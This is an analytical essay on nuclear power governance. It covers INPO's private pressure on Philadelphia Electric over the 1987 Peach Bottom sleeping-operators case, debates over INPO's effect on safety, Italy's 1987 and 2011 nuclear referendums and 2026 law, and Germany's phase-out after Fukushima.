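On 24 March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission heard that operators at Peach Bottom, a plant with two working reactors in Pennsylvania, had been sleeping in the control room. A week later it ordered the owner, Philadelphia Electric, to shut Unit 3 within 36 hours; Unit 2 was already down for refuelling. By then INPO had been privately warning the company for more than two years.

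INPO's dealings with a member seldom become public, but these did. In January 1988 INPO's president, Zack Pate, sent the utility's board a twelve-page history of the case, and the utility's president, Austin (1988), had to forward it to the NRC. The table lists the main actions of INPO and the NRC side by side.

| Date | INPO | NRC |
|---|---|---|
| December 1984 | Finds declining performance and tells the two top executives | |
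| December 1985 | Returns early and rates the plant 5, the lowest grade | |
| June 1986 | | Criticises management and fines the company $200,000 |
| October 1986 | Raises the rating to 4 | |
| November 1986 | | Chairman meets the chief executive privately |
| March 1987 | | Orders the shutdown |
| September 1987 | Lowers the rating to 5 again | Chairman rebukes the executives in public |
| January 1988 | Writes to the board | |
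| August 1988 | | Proposes a $1.25 million fine |

INPO's diagnosis was largely right from the start. In January 1985 it told the company that managers were unwilling to confront poor work, and that plant managers expected headquarters to overrule them if they did. A year later Pate wrote to the chief executive, James Everett, that standards were "unacceptably low". The executives were so defensive at the next meeting that INPO sent Everett a special letter about it. Then in March 1986 operators mishandled control rods, which regulate the reactor's power. Similar errors had happened at other plants, and Pate complained that the company had not trained its operators on them. INPO's system for sharing experience distributed such lessons but could not force utilities to teach them.

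The NRC's own warnings were no more effective. When it imposed the $200,000 fine, it described a pattern of inattention and a "generally complacent attitude" among the operators. Neither body discovered that the operators were asleep. Engineers from General Electric, whom the company had hired in late 1986 to make the operators more professional, reported it to management without result and then went to the NRC.

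In the company's own interviews, which it was reluctant to show INPO, witnesses described worse conduct, including video games, rubber-band fights and at least one occasion when everybody in the control room was asleep. Management had told INPO much less than the witnesses described.

Even after the shutdown, the executives blamed the operators. In August 1987 Pate told a committee of the board that the company's basic approach had not changed. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987) reports that in September the NRC's chairman, Lando Zech, gave the executives what his spokesman called "the strongest tongue-lashing I've ever heard him give". In October Everett asked INPO's visitors, in effect, why they were bringing him all these problems when the company had just reorganised.

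Pate went over Everett's head and sent his letter of 11 January 1988 to the board. He called the conduct at the plant "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". He wrote that the company had removed shift superintendents and the plant manager, but had apparently held nobody at headquarters accountable. He also asked Everett to give copies to NEIL and to the other utilities that owned shares in the plant, and to let the NRC's senior officials read it. In his covering note to the NRC, Austin accepted full responsibility on behalf of senior management, though he thought the letter raised "no new substantive issues".

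Austin resigned on 3 February and Everett retired on 13 April, according to the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert, which blames INPO's criticism for both departures. The company's press release, in the NRC's files, describes both departures as retirements, gives no reason, and says that Everett would stay on the board. The campaigners are probably at least partly right, because both men had kept their jobs through nine months of shutdown and then left within about three months of the letter. Corbin McNeill, the new head of the company's nuclear operations, was already there on loan from one of the plant's co-owners.

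The $1.25 million penalty was the largest in the NRC's history, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988). It was much smaller than the cost of keeping the plant shut, which a company spokesman put at $300 million by April 1989, when the NRC approved a restart. Replacement electricity was costing an extra $5 million a month in late 1987. Three of the plant's co-owners sued.

INPO's private pressure therefore failed while the executives who received it could ignore it. It worked once the regulator had made the plant a financial disaster and Pate had also taken INPO's criticism to people with power over management. Without the NRC, INPO would probably have kept sending Everett accurate letters to no effect. But the NRC's order only shut the plant. The company then removed operators and plant managers from their jobs but left its executives in place, and it was Pate who told the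 board that this was unfair and wouldn't work.

### Whether it made plants safer

In 1980 American reactors ran about 60% of the time. By 2010 their average capacity factor had been above 90% for three years, according to Claims Journal, and utility executives gave INPO much of the credit. Camacho reports that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology modelled INPO's effects in 1998 and found fewer unplanned shutdowns and more time at full output. INPO says that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million, so a utility would have a good financial reason to take INPO's advice, whatever its views on safety.

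INPO also counts "consequential events", which it regards as precursors to more serious ones. In 2020 it set out to halve them within ten years, and Place says the industry has beaten the target every year so far. That is encouraging, but INPO defines the events and its members report them.

It is much harder to say how much INPO contributed to the improvement. Every American utility with a reactor is a member, so there are no non-members to compare. Devanney thinks INPO is far more effective than the NRC, but still attributes much of the rise in capacity factors during the 1980s to electricity demand catching up with the surplus of power stations, which let reactors run closer to full capacity.

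Deregulation is another possible explanation. From the late 1990s, many states let power plants sell electricity at market prices, so owners there lost money whenever a reactor stood idle. Before then, they could often pass the cost to customers. Deregulation came too late to explain anything that happened in the 1980s, but it gave companies a strong reason to shorten refuelling and avoid breakdowns while INPO was pressing them to do the same.

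Simulators and better training must have helped too. In Time's *Lessons Learned in a Year*, an INPO spokesman said that before the accident the industry had trained people to run plants "as if they always ran correctly". The NRC ordered much of the new simulator training and INPO later accredited the programmes, so it is very difficult to separate their contributions. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* lists self-regulation as one of four reasons for the industry's improvement, along with leadership, safety culture and first-line supervisors, all of which INPO also worked on.

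The output figures may show, at most, that INPO did not make plants less productive. They are a weaker guide to safety, because a plant can raise its capacity factor by putting off an inspection.

### Davis-Besse, secrecy and cost

Lyman (2009) calls the Davis-Besse incident the most severe recent near miss in the United States. The NRC let the plant's owner delay a shutdown for leak inspections of pipes on top of the reactor vessel. When workers did the inspections in early 2002, they found that boric acid from the cooling water had eaten through the vessel's thick steel lid, leaving only a thin stainless-steel lining to hold in the pressure.

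Corrosion on that scale takes years. INPO evaluated the plant during that time but did not stop the corrosion, and neither did the NRC, which had inspectors and legal power. The case weakens the claim that two overlapping systems will catch what one misses, at least when both depend on a plant's managers to look for trouble and report it. Outsiders cannot easily judge INPO's share of the failure because its evaluations are confidential.

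Defenders of that confidentiality argue that people admit more to colleagues than to a regulator or a newspaper. One comment under Devanney's post, apparently from someone who had worked at a plant, supports a similar point. The commenter disliked INPO's inspections at least as much as the NRC's, but said staff would "bend over backwards" to please INPO, while they would fight the NRC when they thought they were right.

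INPO had given Peach Bottom its worst rating more than a year before the shutdown, but people living nearby had no way of knowing. In September 1988 Governor Robert Casey's administration ordered Philadelphia Electric and INPO to hand over their files, after months of failing to persuade the company. The utility appealed, and did not agree to let the state see confidential material until February 1989.

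A related worry is whether INPO is independent, since utilities pay for it and their chief executives make up its board. Place says that they expect INPO to be demanding, and Pate's letter suggests that it can be. Devanney has a different complaint, that the large utilities control INPO and have little reason to welcome new competitors.

He also thinks INPO costs too much. He estimates that a plant's dues are about as large as its liability insurance premium, and he says that INPO, as a monopoly, has become bloated and obsessed with paperwork. It defines safety culture as making nuclear safety the "overriding priority", which leaves nobody to ask whether a precaution is worth its cost. He would instead have competing inspection firms answer to the insurers, as they do in shipping. That would counter excessive caution, although insurers might not want to share experience as freely as the utilities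 do.

### The World Association of Nuclear Operators and other copies

After Chernobyl, the same fear of other operators' accidents spread abroad. Nuclear operators formed the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) about ten years after INPO, to share operating experience across borders. *Our history* lists more than 120 members and over 430 reactors, nearly all the world's power reactors, and regional centres in Atlanta, Paris, Moscow and Tokyo. Another centre is under development in Shanghai.

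WANO seems to be weaker than INPO. Place says that INPO has more resources and that its methods have had longer to mature, and INPO has recently been helping WANO adopt continuous monitoring similar to its own. Politics also hampers WANO, and several utilities have moved from its Moscow centre to its Paris centre since Russia invaded Ukraine. WANO had existed for about two decades when the reactors at Fukushima Daiichi melted down. It is backed only by national regulators of very uneven strength, with no equivalent of the NRC.

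The oil industry considered creating its own version of INPO after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon spill in the Gulf of Mexico. Two INPO officials appeared before the White House commission on the spill that August, and the commission's co-chairman, Bill Reilly, said it might recommend a similar body for offshore drilling, in addition to strong federal regulation. The American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association, set up a Center for Offshore Safety the following year. Morris argued that a body like INPO would have spread lessons about well pressure and drilling practice long before the accident.

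In 1979 most utilities sold electricity in their own territories, so they had little to lose by telling one another how they ran a plant. Oil companies lack this advantage because they compete directly, and Marvin Fertel, who led the nuclear industry's policy organisation, would say only that there must be "components that are transferable". People still propose copying INPO in other fields. For example, *We Need an INPO for Wildfires* (Public Utilities Fortnightly, 2025) proposed a similar body for the fires that threaten electricity companies.

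### The start-ups of 2026

Some newcomers to the nuclear industry are now unsure about joining INPO. The Department of Energy is running a pilot programme for advanced reactors, with a target of sustained fission by 4 July 2026. In April Camacho found that only one of the nine companies in the pilot, Natura Resources, belonged to INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Oklo hoped to join within the year, while Aalo Atomics, Deep Fission and Last Energy said they might join but made no commitment. Radiant and Terrestrial Energy replied without saying whether they would join, and Antares and Valar Atomics did not reply.

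New reactor developers have some good reasons to hesitate about joining INPO. INPO built its methods around large conventional reactors, and an adviser to Aalo said it was too early to commit before the NRC had settled how it would oversee very small commercial ones. Developers also want to protect their designs, so INPO has been signing non-disclosure agreements before talking to them. But Scott Morris, a former NRC official, said newcomers have never seen the benefits and suspect more red tape. INPO says it has 11 suppliers in its programme and is in touch with most of the leading developers.

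Place argues for joining on the same grounds as Lee did in 1980, that a serious event at any plant hurts them all. In 1979 the utilities were all exposed to each other's accidents, but for now the risk falls mostly on one side. The owners of 94 working reactors could lose a great deal through a start-up's mistake, while a start-up that hasn't built its reactor yet has little to lose when somebody else has an accident.

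The other sources of pressure are also weak at this stage. The training rule will apply to companies that license reactors through the NRC's two established routes, but the pilot projects can get authorisation from the Department of Energy instead. Place says INPO hasn't decided what it will do in those cases. Insurers may matter more later, since they consult INPO's practices when deciding whether to cover a reactor and at what price.

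The NRC is planning fewer inspections at power plants. Nieh has defended the cuts by citing the strength of the industry's own safety culture. The utilities spent more than forty years building that culture through INPO, which most of the pilot companies have not yet joined.

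## Chernobyl and Italy's 1987 referendum

Italy gave up its reactors after Chernobyl, whereas American utilities had kept nearly all their working reactors after 1979 and tried to run them better. In November 1987, eighteen months after the accident, Italians voted to repeal three legal provisions that supported the nuclear programme, and by July 1990 the government had decided to close every plant. But the programme had fallen far behind its targets before the accident, and none of the three questions proposed closing a plant.

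### The programme in early 1986

Italy had built four power reactors, but by 1986 only three could still run. Garigliano, a small plant from 1964, had stopped after an incident in August 1978. Latina and Trino were about as old as Garigliano, and each had a capacity of less than 300 megawatts. Caorso, in full operation since 1981, was the only large one, at 850 megawatts. The three remaining reactors had a combined capacity of about 1,340 megawatts, roughly that of one large modern reactor.

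Planners had expected far more. Their targets in the table come from World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Italy*, a country profile by an industry body, and from Nebbia (2011), in *Bisogno di storia*. Giorgio Nebbia, who sat on a government safety commission in 1979, campaigned against the programme, so his account is partisan, but he goes through the energy plans one by one.

| Year of plan | Nuclear capacity planned | Source |
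|---|---|---|
| 1966 | 12,000 MW by 1980 | World Nuclear Association |
| 1975 | 20,400–26,400 MW in 1985; 46,100–62,100 MW in 1990 | Nebbia |
| 1977 | 12 or 13 plants at once, eight more after 1985 | Nebbia |
| 1981 | At least 6,000 MW at three sites, besides Montalto di Castro | Both |
| March 1986 | 8,000 MW at four sites, including Montalto di Castro | Nebbia |

According to Nebbia, it soon became clear that the 1975 plan overestimated demand, as American utilities had done, and that there wasn't enough money for so many plants. By March 1986 Enel, the state electricity company, was building only at Montalto di Castro, on the coast north of Rome. It had ordered the two reactors there in the 1970s and begun construction in 1982. The other new plants were supposed to share a standard design based on an American reactor. More than four years after the government adopted that idea, the first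 of them, a second plant at Trino, had progressed so little that Nebbia describes it as never begun.

The main obstacle was finding towns that would accept a plant. After a large march in Termoli in December 1978, the government dropped its proposed site in the Molise region. In January 1983 Parliament passed a law that paid municipalities for hosting plants and allowed CIPE, a committee of economic ministers, to choose a site itself if local authorities missed the deadline. The towns still refused. In a local vote at Viadana in Lombardy in 1984, 91% were against a plant, and the following year San Benedetto Po voted 4,876 to 549 against one. Two towns in Puglia went to court. When CIPE approved its last plan on 20 March 1986, it still had no sites for the plants in Lombardy and Puglia.

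Support on the left was also weakening. *Una catastrofe necessaria?* (Serventi Longhi, 2026) reports that delegates at the early March 1986 congress of the CGIL, the largest trade union confederation, voted 623 to 376 for a motion that accepted limited and closely controlled use of nuclear power. In April, about two weeks before the accident, an anti-nuclear motion at the Communist Party's congress fell just short of a majority.

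### From the accident to the ballot

Fallout from Chernobyl reached Italy, and the authorities issued and withdrew contradictory orders about which vegetables and cheese were safe. Opponents of nuclear power marched in Rome on 10 May. In July a coalition of environmental groups, Greens, young Communists and small left-wing parties began collecting signatures for a referendum.

The historian Wilko Graf von Hardenberg, writing for the Environment & Society Portal, argues that only the widespread fear of the radioactive cloud gave the referendum campaign enough momentum. Activists had called for a referendum since the late 1970s, when the small Radical Party took up the cause, but they had lacked the support of a large party. After the accident, the Socialists, who were in the governing coalition, and the Communists, who led the opposition, both backed the campaign despite having traditionally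 supported nuclear power. The Christian Democrats, the largest party in government, feared losing votes and left the matter to their supporters' consciences. Hardenberg thinks most parties stopped weighing risks against benefits and pursued immediate political gain.

That seems fairer to the Socialists than to the Communists, nearly half of whose congress had voted against nuclear power before the accident. The change was also slower than a list of party positions suggests. On 5 May Fausto Bertinotti, who had led the minority in the CGIL, asked its leadership to demand a complete moratorium. Bruno Trentin, another CGIL leader, called this "unacceptable", and the general secretary worried about layoffs of 10,000 to 15,000 workers. The union's energy federation complained of sudden conversions among ministers and party leaders. Years later Trentin still thought the reaction to Chernobyl had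 done more harm than nuclear electricity, but he admitted that it had forced many governments to change course, and agreed that people perhaps sometimes needed catastrophes.

Craxi's government halted work at nuclear construction sites on 10 October 1986, four days after a big demonstration at Montalto and a year before the referendum. In February 1987 the government held a national conference on energy. The World Nuclear Association says the conference generally favoured continuing the programme, but by then the referendum campaign was well under way.

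Under Article 75 of the Italian constitution, voters can repeal all or part of a law but not write a new one. The constitutional court, the Corte costituzionale, must first approve the question. In 1981 it refused to allow a vote on most of the procedure for siting nuclear plants. Perhaps partly for that reason, the new campaign targeted narrower provisions. The court admitted all three questions in *Sentenza 25/1987*, decided on 16 January 1987 and released on 3 February.

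### What the questions asked

On 8 and 9 November 1987, Italians voted on the three nuclear questions and two others about the justice system. Turnout was just over 65%, according to Giornale di Brescia's *Perché il nucleare può tornare dopo due referendum che hanno detto «no»*.

| What a yes vote would repeal | Law | Yes |
|---|---|---|
| CIPE's power to choose the site of a nuclear plant when local authorities had not decided in time | 1983 | 80.57% |
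| Payments to municipalities and regions that hosted nuclear or coal plants | 1983 | 79.71% |
| Enel's right to take part in building and running nuclear plants abroad | 1973 | 71.86% |

The first two repeals mattered most for future plants because they removed both of the government's ways of overcoming local opposition, which were choosing a site over the objections of local authorities and winning them over with these payments. The sums were substantial. One clause in the ballot text published by Comune di Rimini (2022) gave regions a single payment of 8,000 lire per kilowatt for certain plants that entered service after 1980. At that rate, a plant as large as Montalto would have brought its region about 16 billion lire.

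A yes vote on the second question would also end payments to towns with coal plants, which suited some campaigners. Three weeks before the vote, l'Unità (1987), the Communist Party's newspaper, urged readers to vote yes on all three nuclear questions and described nuclear power as an attempt to preserve a policy of waste and giant power stations. In the same issue, Enzo Tiezzi put coal plants in the same category. The third question was aimed at projects such as Superphénix, a French reactor in which Enel held a one-third stake.

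A voter could have said yes to all three nuclear questions and still wanted Caorso to keep running, but few people at the time seem to have read the result that way. The day after the polls closed, la Repubblica's *E' nato il superpartito di chi non va a votare* (1987) called the result a strong and "perhaps definitive" brake on nuclear energy in Italy.

### From repeal to closure

According to the Senato della Repubblica's *Dossier 273*, a research paper for Italian senators, reading the three yes votes as ruling out any further nuclear activity was a political choice. Giovanni Goria's government began with a moratorium rather than a full exit. It stopped work on the second Trino plant, closed Latina, and ordered safety reviews of Caorso and the existing Trino reactor. It also commissioned a study of whether Enel could convert its almost finished plant at Montalto to another fuel, and a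 later government decided to turn it into a conventional power station. From 1988 the national energy plan allowed only research on "intrinsically safe" reactors. A 40-megawatt prototype at Latina, which Enel had ordered in 1972, was ready that year but never ran.

Sources give different years for the reactors' closure, mostly because some use the year a reactor last ran and others the year the government decided to close it permanently. L'Unione Sarda's *La nuova vita del nucleare dopo quarant'anni di esilio* gives the year of last operation, and the World Nuclear Association gives the year of the government's decision.

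| Reactor | Last ran | Formal closure |
|---|---|---|
| Garigliano | August 1978 | 1982 |
| Latina | Autumn 1986 | December 1987 |
| Trino | 1987 | July 1990 |
| Caorso | Autumn 1986 | July 1990 |

The sources give conflicting dates for when the reactors stopped. Nebbia says Caorso stopped in 1988, and he gives two dates for Latina, 1986 and after the referendum. WISE, an anti-nuclear group, says Trino and Caorso closed in 1990. If L'Unione Sarda is right, at most one Italian reactor was still running when people voted, and the 1990 decision was about whether to restart two idle plants.

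### How much the accident did, and what it cost

Chernobyl affected some parts of the programme more than others. The government would probably never have built the plants for Lombardy and Puglia, since it had spent about ten years failing to find sites for them. Latina and Trino were more than twenty years old and would have closed before long. For these plants, Chernobyl at most hastened an outcome that was already likely.

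Chernobyl does seem to be why Italy gave up Montalto and Caorso. Caorso had been in full operation for only five years. Montalto had its permits and most of its funding, and in March 1986 the government still intended to finish it. Without the accident, the Socialists would have had little reason to change sides, and the Communists couldn't have stopped the plant while in opposition. The second Trino plant is hard to judge because it had little more than a site.

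The plants Italy gave up were too small to explain most of the gap between its electricity prices and France's, though the usual argument is that the decision has made Italian electricity expensive ever since. Italian households paid 25.7 euro cents per kilowatt-hour in late 2023, over 4 cents more than French ones. The World Nuclear Association cites these prices and writes of "major costs for the whole economy", but it doesn't estimate how much of the gap came from the closures. If the three existing reactors had run at 80% of capacity, they would have produced about 9 terawatt-hours a year, or 3% of the electricity Italy used in 2024. Montalto would have raised this to about 8%. Only the whole plan of March 1986 would have supplied close to a quarter.

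The loss is very large only if the government would otherwise have built the plants that towns had blocked for a decade. A smaller estimate is easier to defend. Enel had to convert a nearly complete nuclear plant and gave up Caorso decades early, but Italy kept using nuclear electricity from its neighbours. In 2024 net imports of 51 terawatt-hours met around 18% of Italy's electricity consumption, and nuclear power generated abroad covered about 5%.

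### The second referendum

Silvio Berlusconi's government promised in May 2008 to start building reactors within five years. A law of July 2009 made nuclear power central to energy policy, and the government wanted it to supply a quarter of the country's electricity by 2030. Enel and the French company EDF planned at least four large reactors, the first to open in 2020.

The opposition party Italy of Values collected signatures for a vote on repealing these measures. The constitutional court approved its question in *Sentenza 28/2011* (2011) on 12 January 2011, two months before the earthquake in Japan. Fukushima therefore didn't cause the second referendum, but it may well have determined whether its result was valid. A referendum is valid only if more than half of eligible voters take part, and none had reached that turnout since 1995. According to Grasso and Meloni (2011), in *Cherno-shima,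 i.e., Italy and Nuclear Energy*, public opinion immediately before the accident was, for the first time since Chernobyl, not against nuclear power, but it turned against it afterwards.

Berlusconi's government responded with a moratorium and rewrote the law, which could have made the vote unnecessary. Italy's highest appeal court instead applied the referendum question to the rewritten law, and Blitz Quotidiano reported that the constitutional court had accepted the new wording. On 12 and 13 June, 94.05% voted for repeal, on a turnout of 54.79% (WISE gives 57%).

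It is difficult to know how many of those people turned out to vote because of Fukushima. The same ballot included the privatisation of water and a law that helped Berlusconi to avoid his trials, and many saw the vote as a verdict on him. Grasso and Meloni, who worked at ENEA, Italy's nuclear research agency, concluded that letting public opinion settle energy policy endangers rational decisions. Their conclusion assumes that the nuclear plan was a good one. Enel's Italian reactors were to be of the same type as the one EDF was building at Flamanville in France, in which Enel had a 12.5% share. Flamanville became so expensive that Enel left the project in December 2012 and took back the €613 million it had contributed.

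### The law of 2026

Giorgia Meloni's government is now trying again, with small modular reactors in place of large ones. The Chamber of Deputies passed its bill by 155 votes to 86 on 4 June 2026, and the Senate gave final approval by 81 to 51 on 23 September (Pagella Politica, *Che cosa prevede la nuova legge sul nucleare approvata al Senato*, 2026). The law came into force on 15 October.

The law gives the government twelve months to write decrees on licensing, safety, waste and siting. It does not authorise any reactor or name a site. ADVANT Nctm's *The Return Of Sustainable Nuclear Power* (2026) notes that under the national energy plan, nuclear power would meet 11 to 22% of demand by 2050. The government hopes for the first plants around 2033 or 2034, according to San Marino RTV's *Nucleare, via libera definitivo del Senato*, but no company can apply to build one until the decrees exist.

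According to Adnkronos' *Nucleare, pubblicata la legge delega*, the decrees must say how the state will choose sites and consult municipalities, and whether it will compensate the areas affected. Both subjects were also at issue in 1987. This could matter legally because the constitutional court ruled in 2012, in a case about local public services, that Parliament may not in substance restore rules that voters have repealed. Grandi (2026), an opponent who wants a third referendum, argues in *Nucleare* that Parliament can return to the subject only if the political situation has changed and the new law has a different object. He thinks the government meets neither condition, because nobody has asked voters whether they have changed their minds and the law still concerns nuclear fission. On the more common reading, set out in Giornale di Brescia, Parliament may legislate on the same subject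 as long as it does not reproduce the old rules. That would leave the decrees more open to legal challenge than the law itself, especially if they bring back a power to override towns.

On 27 November the energy minister, Gilberto Pichetto Fratin, told a meeting of Italian municipalities that the draft decrees would be ready in about ten days, Teleborsa's *Nucleare, Pichetto* (2026) reported. A week later he said they were practically settled, according to ANSA's *Pichetto Fratin, 'su nucleare green pronta proposta di decreti attuativi'*. They still need legal and budget checks, then opinions from regional and local authorities and parliamentary committees.

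Public opinion is more favourable than it was at either referendum. A poll in June 2026 found about 55% in support of new-generation plants, with the strongest support among people too young to remember Chernobyl, according to the Los Angeles Times' *40 years after Chernobyl, Italy greenlights a return to nuclear energy* (2026). However, national support doesn't guarantee a site for nuclear facilities. Italy still has no permanent store for the waste from its first four reactors, and the areas the authorities consider suitable include eight in Sardinia, spread over fourteen municipalities.

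## Fukushima and Germany's phase-out

Germany gave up far more nuclear power than Italy had ever built. In early 2011 it had 17 reactors, which supplied around a quarter of its electricity, according to World Nuclear News' *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants* (2026). Four days after the earthquake in Japan, Chancellor Angela Merkel and the state governments agreed to switch off the seven oldest, which never ran again. The German parliament had already passed a law in 2002 to close every reactor, and Merkel's coalition had relaxed it only three months before the accident. Fukushima shortened the reactors' operation by an average of about twelve years compared with the relaxed law, but by much less compared with the 2002 law.

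### The exit of 2002 and the extension of 2010

The Social Democrats and the Greens came to power together in 1998, promising to end nuclear power. In June 2000 Gerhard Schröder's government settled the terms with the utilities that owned the reactors. They signed the agreement on 11 June 2001 (Money.pl, *Niemcy popełniły błąd*, 2026), and the phase-out law came into force in April 2002. It banned new reactors and limited how much more electricity each existing one could produce, based on a working life of 32 years. Owners could transfer part of an old reactor's allowance to a newer one, so the law set no closing dates, but officials expected the last reactor to use up its allowance in about 2022. In return, the government promised not to force reactors out sooner through special taxes or safety demands.

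Merkel's Christian Democrats had always opposed this deal. In 2009 they formed a coalition with the Free Democrats, a pro-business party, and in October 2010 the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, voted to extend the lives of the seven reactors that had started by 1980 by eight years and those of the ten newer ones by fourteen. The last reactor would have run until the mid-2030s. The utilities had to pay a new tax on nuclear fuel and contribute to a fund for renewable energy.

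Merkel called nuclear power a bridge to renewables, and her law kept the ban on new reactors. The main parties were therefore arguing almost entirely about when, rather than whether, Germany would leave nuclear power. The extension was also insecure. By the end of February 2011, Social Democrat and Green members of parliament and five state governments had challenged it in the Federal Constitutional Court because the coalition had not put it to a vote in the upper house. The Social Democrats and Greens also promised to repeal it if they won the next federal election.

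### The spring of 2011

On 12 March, the day after the earthquake, about 60,000 people formed a human chain from the Neckarwestheim nuclear plant to Stuttgart, the capital of Baden-Württemberg. The organisers had planned it weeks earlier as a protest against the extension of reactor lifetimes. On 14 March Merkel suspended the extension for three months, and the next day she and the premiers of the states with reactors announced that the seven oldest reactors would shut down for that period. An eighth, Krümmel, was already out of service and had hardly run since a fire in 2007. Brunsbüttel, one of the seven, had not run since that year.

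Baden-Württemberg voted on 27 March. The Christian Democrats had governed the state since 1953, and their premier, Stefan Mappus, was among the strongest supporters of extending reactor lives. In December 2010 his government had bought 45% of EnBW, the utility that owned all four of the state's working reactors. The Christian Democrats remained the largest party with 39%, but the Greens doubled their share to 24% and could govern with the Social Democrats, who won 23%. In May Winfried Kretschmann became the first Green premier of a German state.

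Meanwhile, the Reactor Safety Commission, a standing panel of technical experts, was one of two bodies advising the government. It assessed how well each reactor would cope with events worse than it was designed for, such as floods, earthquakes, a long loss of power or an aircraft crash. In mid-May it reported that German plants were better protected against flooding and power loss than Fukushima Daiichi. They were weaker against aircraft crashes, and the owners of four of the oldest reactors could not prove that the buildings would withstand being hit by even a small plane. The panel did not recommend closing any reactor.

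Merkel also appointed a 17-member Ethics Commission to judge which risks society should accept. Its leaders were Klaus Töpfer, a former Christian Democrat environment minister, and Matthias Kleiner, the president of the German Research Foundation. Some members thought nobody could weigh a nuclear catastrophe against other harms, because its damage has no clear limit in space or time. Others were willing to compare nuclear power with coal and gas on health, climate and cost. Both groups believed safer alternatives were available, so on 30 May the commission advised the government to phase out nuclear power within ten years and keep the eight idle reactors shut.

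Fritz Vahrenholt and Björn Peters, whose pro-nuclear book is the basis of Mondo's *Najluđi potez Angele Merkel*, complain that the Ethics Commission had three church representatives and only one from industry, and that its mandate practically dictated the answer. Their complaint has some merit, because the government had already switched the reactors off, and it followed the commission's advice although the engineers had found no urgent danger. But the engineers' panel could only describe the safety margins. Somebody still had to decide whether those margins were good enough, and in 2002 parliament had decided that they were not good enough to keep reactors running indefinitely.

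The Bundestag passed the new law on 30 June by 513 votes to 79, with 8 abstentions. Most of the votes against came from the Left Party, which wanted a faster exit. The law took effect in August and replaced the open-ended allowances with fixed dates:

| Latest closing date | Reactors |
|---|---|
| August 2011 (at once) | Biblis A and B, Brunsbüttel, Isar 1, Krümmel, Neckarwestheim 1, Philippsburg 1, Unterweser |
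| End of 2015 | Grafenrheinfeld |
| End of 2017 | Gundremmingen B |
| End of 2019 | Philippsburg 2 |
| End of 2021 | Brokdorf, Grohnde, Gundremmingen C |
| End of 2022 | Emsland, Isar 2, Neckarwestheim 2 |

The final date was almost the same as the one officials had expected under the 2002 law. Most of the seven oldest reactors would also have used up their original allowances within a year or two of the accident, unless their owners had transferred more from elsewhere. For the German programme as a whole, the accident mostly cancelled the extension, and it is much harder to argue that it started the exit.

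### Why an accident in Japan closed reactors in Germany

The accident revealed little about German reactors in particular. None of them stood on a coast exposed to large tsunamis, and half of the eight that closed were pressurised water reactors, a different type from those at Fukushima. Merkel gave a more general reason in June 2011, when she told the Bundestag that Fukushima had changed her view because it happened in a highly developed country that she had expected to control the risk. This was a fair point, since the world's accident record was already worse than the industry's estimates had implied. But it applied equally to every country with reactors, and very few of them did what Germany did.

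Part of the explanation is that opponents of nuclear power were already well organised. In 1975 farmers, winegrowers and students occupied the site of a planned plant at Wyhl in Baden-Württemberg, and the utility eventually abandoned it. Large protests followed at Brokdorf in the north and at Gorleben, where the government wanted to store nuclear waste. People from this movement helped found the Green Party in 1980, which entered the Bundestag in 1983. After Chernobyl, whose fallout contaminated parts of southern Germany, the Social Democrats also adopted a policy of leaving nuclear power within ten years. No new German reactor has joined the grid since 1989.

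Carolina Mattsson's undergraduate thesis, *Abrupt Changes in Nuclear Power Development* (2014), compares West Germany with Japan and France to explain why the same accidents derail nuclear programmes in some countries and not in others. Mattsson finds that a reversal is most likely where national parties compete over nuclear power, and also more likely where government is less centralised and the country depends less on imported energy. Germany fits on each count, with a party built on opposition to reactors, powerful state governments that held elections at different times, and large reserves of lignite, a soft brown coal. Six countries are far too few to test a theory with so many variables, but party competition in particular matches what happened in Germany in 2011.

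Ministers were certainly thinking about the election. Three days before the vote, the Süddeutsche Zeitung published minutes of a meeting on 14 March at which the economics minister, Rainer Brüderle, had apparently told industrialists that the moratorium was a response to the coming state elections. Brüderle said the minutes were wrong, and the director of the industry federation resigned over the leak. Vahrenholt and Peters go further and call the election the real reason for the phase-out. The timing supports this explanation better for the moratorium than for the law. By June the Christian Democrats had already lost Baden-Württemberg, and they could have let the three-month moratorium run out. They probably feared losing the next federal election in the same way, and with the Greens at record levels in the polls, returning to the extension would have been very damaging.

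Renewables made the exit look practical. They supplied about 17% of Germany's electricity in 2010, up from under 7% ten years earlier, largely because a law passed in 2000 guaranteed their owners a fixed price for every unit they sold. Without a replacement for nuclear power, which supplied a quarter of the country's electricity, the government would have found it much harder to promise an exit, regardless of public opinion.

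Without the accident, Merkel's extension would probably have lasted at least until the 2013 federal election, but perhaps not much longer. She needed the Social Democrats to form a government that year, and they would have wanted concessions on nuclear power. The Constitutional Court might also have struck the extension down before then. The accident took away a chance of another decade or so of operation, though nobody can say how good that chance was.

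### Compensation

The utilities fought the closures in court. RWE, which owned the two Biblis reactors, won a ruling in 2013 that the March 2011 shutdown order had been unlawful, partly because the state of Hesse had not given the company a proper hearing. The more important case reached the Constitutional Court, which ruled in December 2016 that the phase-out law was mostly valid. The judges ordered compensation for electricity that RWE and the Swedish state company Vattenfall had been entitled to produce under the 2002 law but could no longer produce in their other reactors. They also ordered compensation for money that owners had invested between December 2010 and March 2011 because they trusted the extension.

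The owners got no compensation for the extra years themselves. The court held that they had not earned those years through their own investment, so the constitution protected the years much less. In effect, the court measured the owners' losses against the 2002 law, and this kept compensation low.

It still took until March 2021 to settle the amount, after the court had rejected the government's first attempt at a compensation law. The four companies received about €2.4 billion in total, and dropped their remaining claims:

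| Company | Compensation |
|---|---|
| Vattenfall | €1,425 million |
| RWE | €880 million |
| EnBW | €80 million |
| PreussenElektra (E.ON) | €42.5 million |

Vattenfall also ended an international arbitration case seeking several billion euros. The state paid more over the fuel tax, which Merkel's coalition had introduced alongside the extension and kept after cancelling the extension. In 2017 the Constitutional Court ruled that the federal government had never had the power to impose the tax, and the utilities got back more than €6 billion.

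### The last three reactors

Emsland, Isar 2 and Neckarwestheim 2 were due to close at the end of 2022. Russia invaded Ukraine that February and then cut its gas deliveries, and electricity prices rose steeply because gas plants often set them. The Greens, by then in government with the Social Democrats and the Free Democrats, would accept at most keeping Isar 2 and Neckarwestheim 2 in reserve for a short time. The Free Democrats wanted all three plants to run until 2024. In October, Chancellor Olaf Scholz settled the dispute by ordering that all three could run until 15 April 2023 at the latest. They ran until then on the fuel they already had, at falling output.

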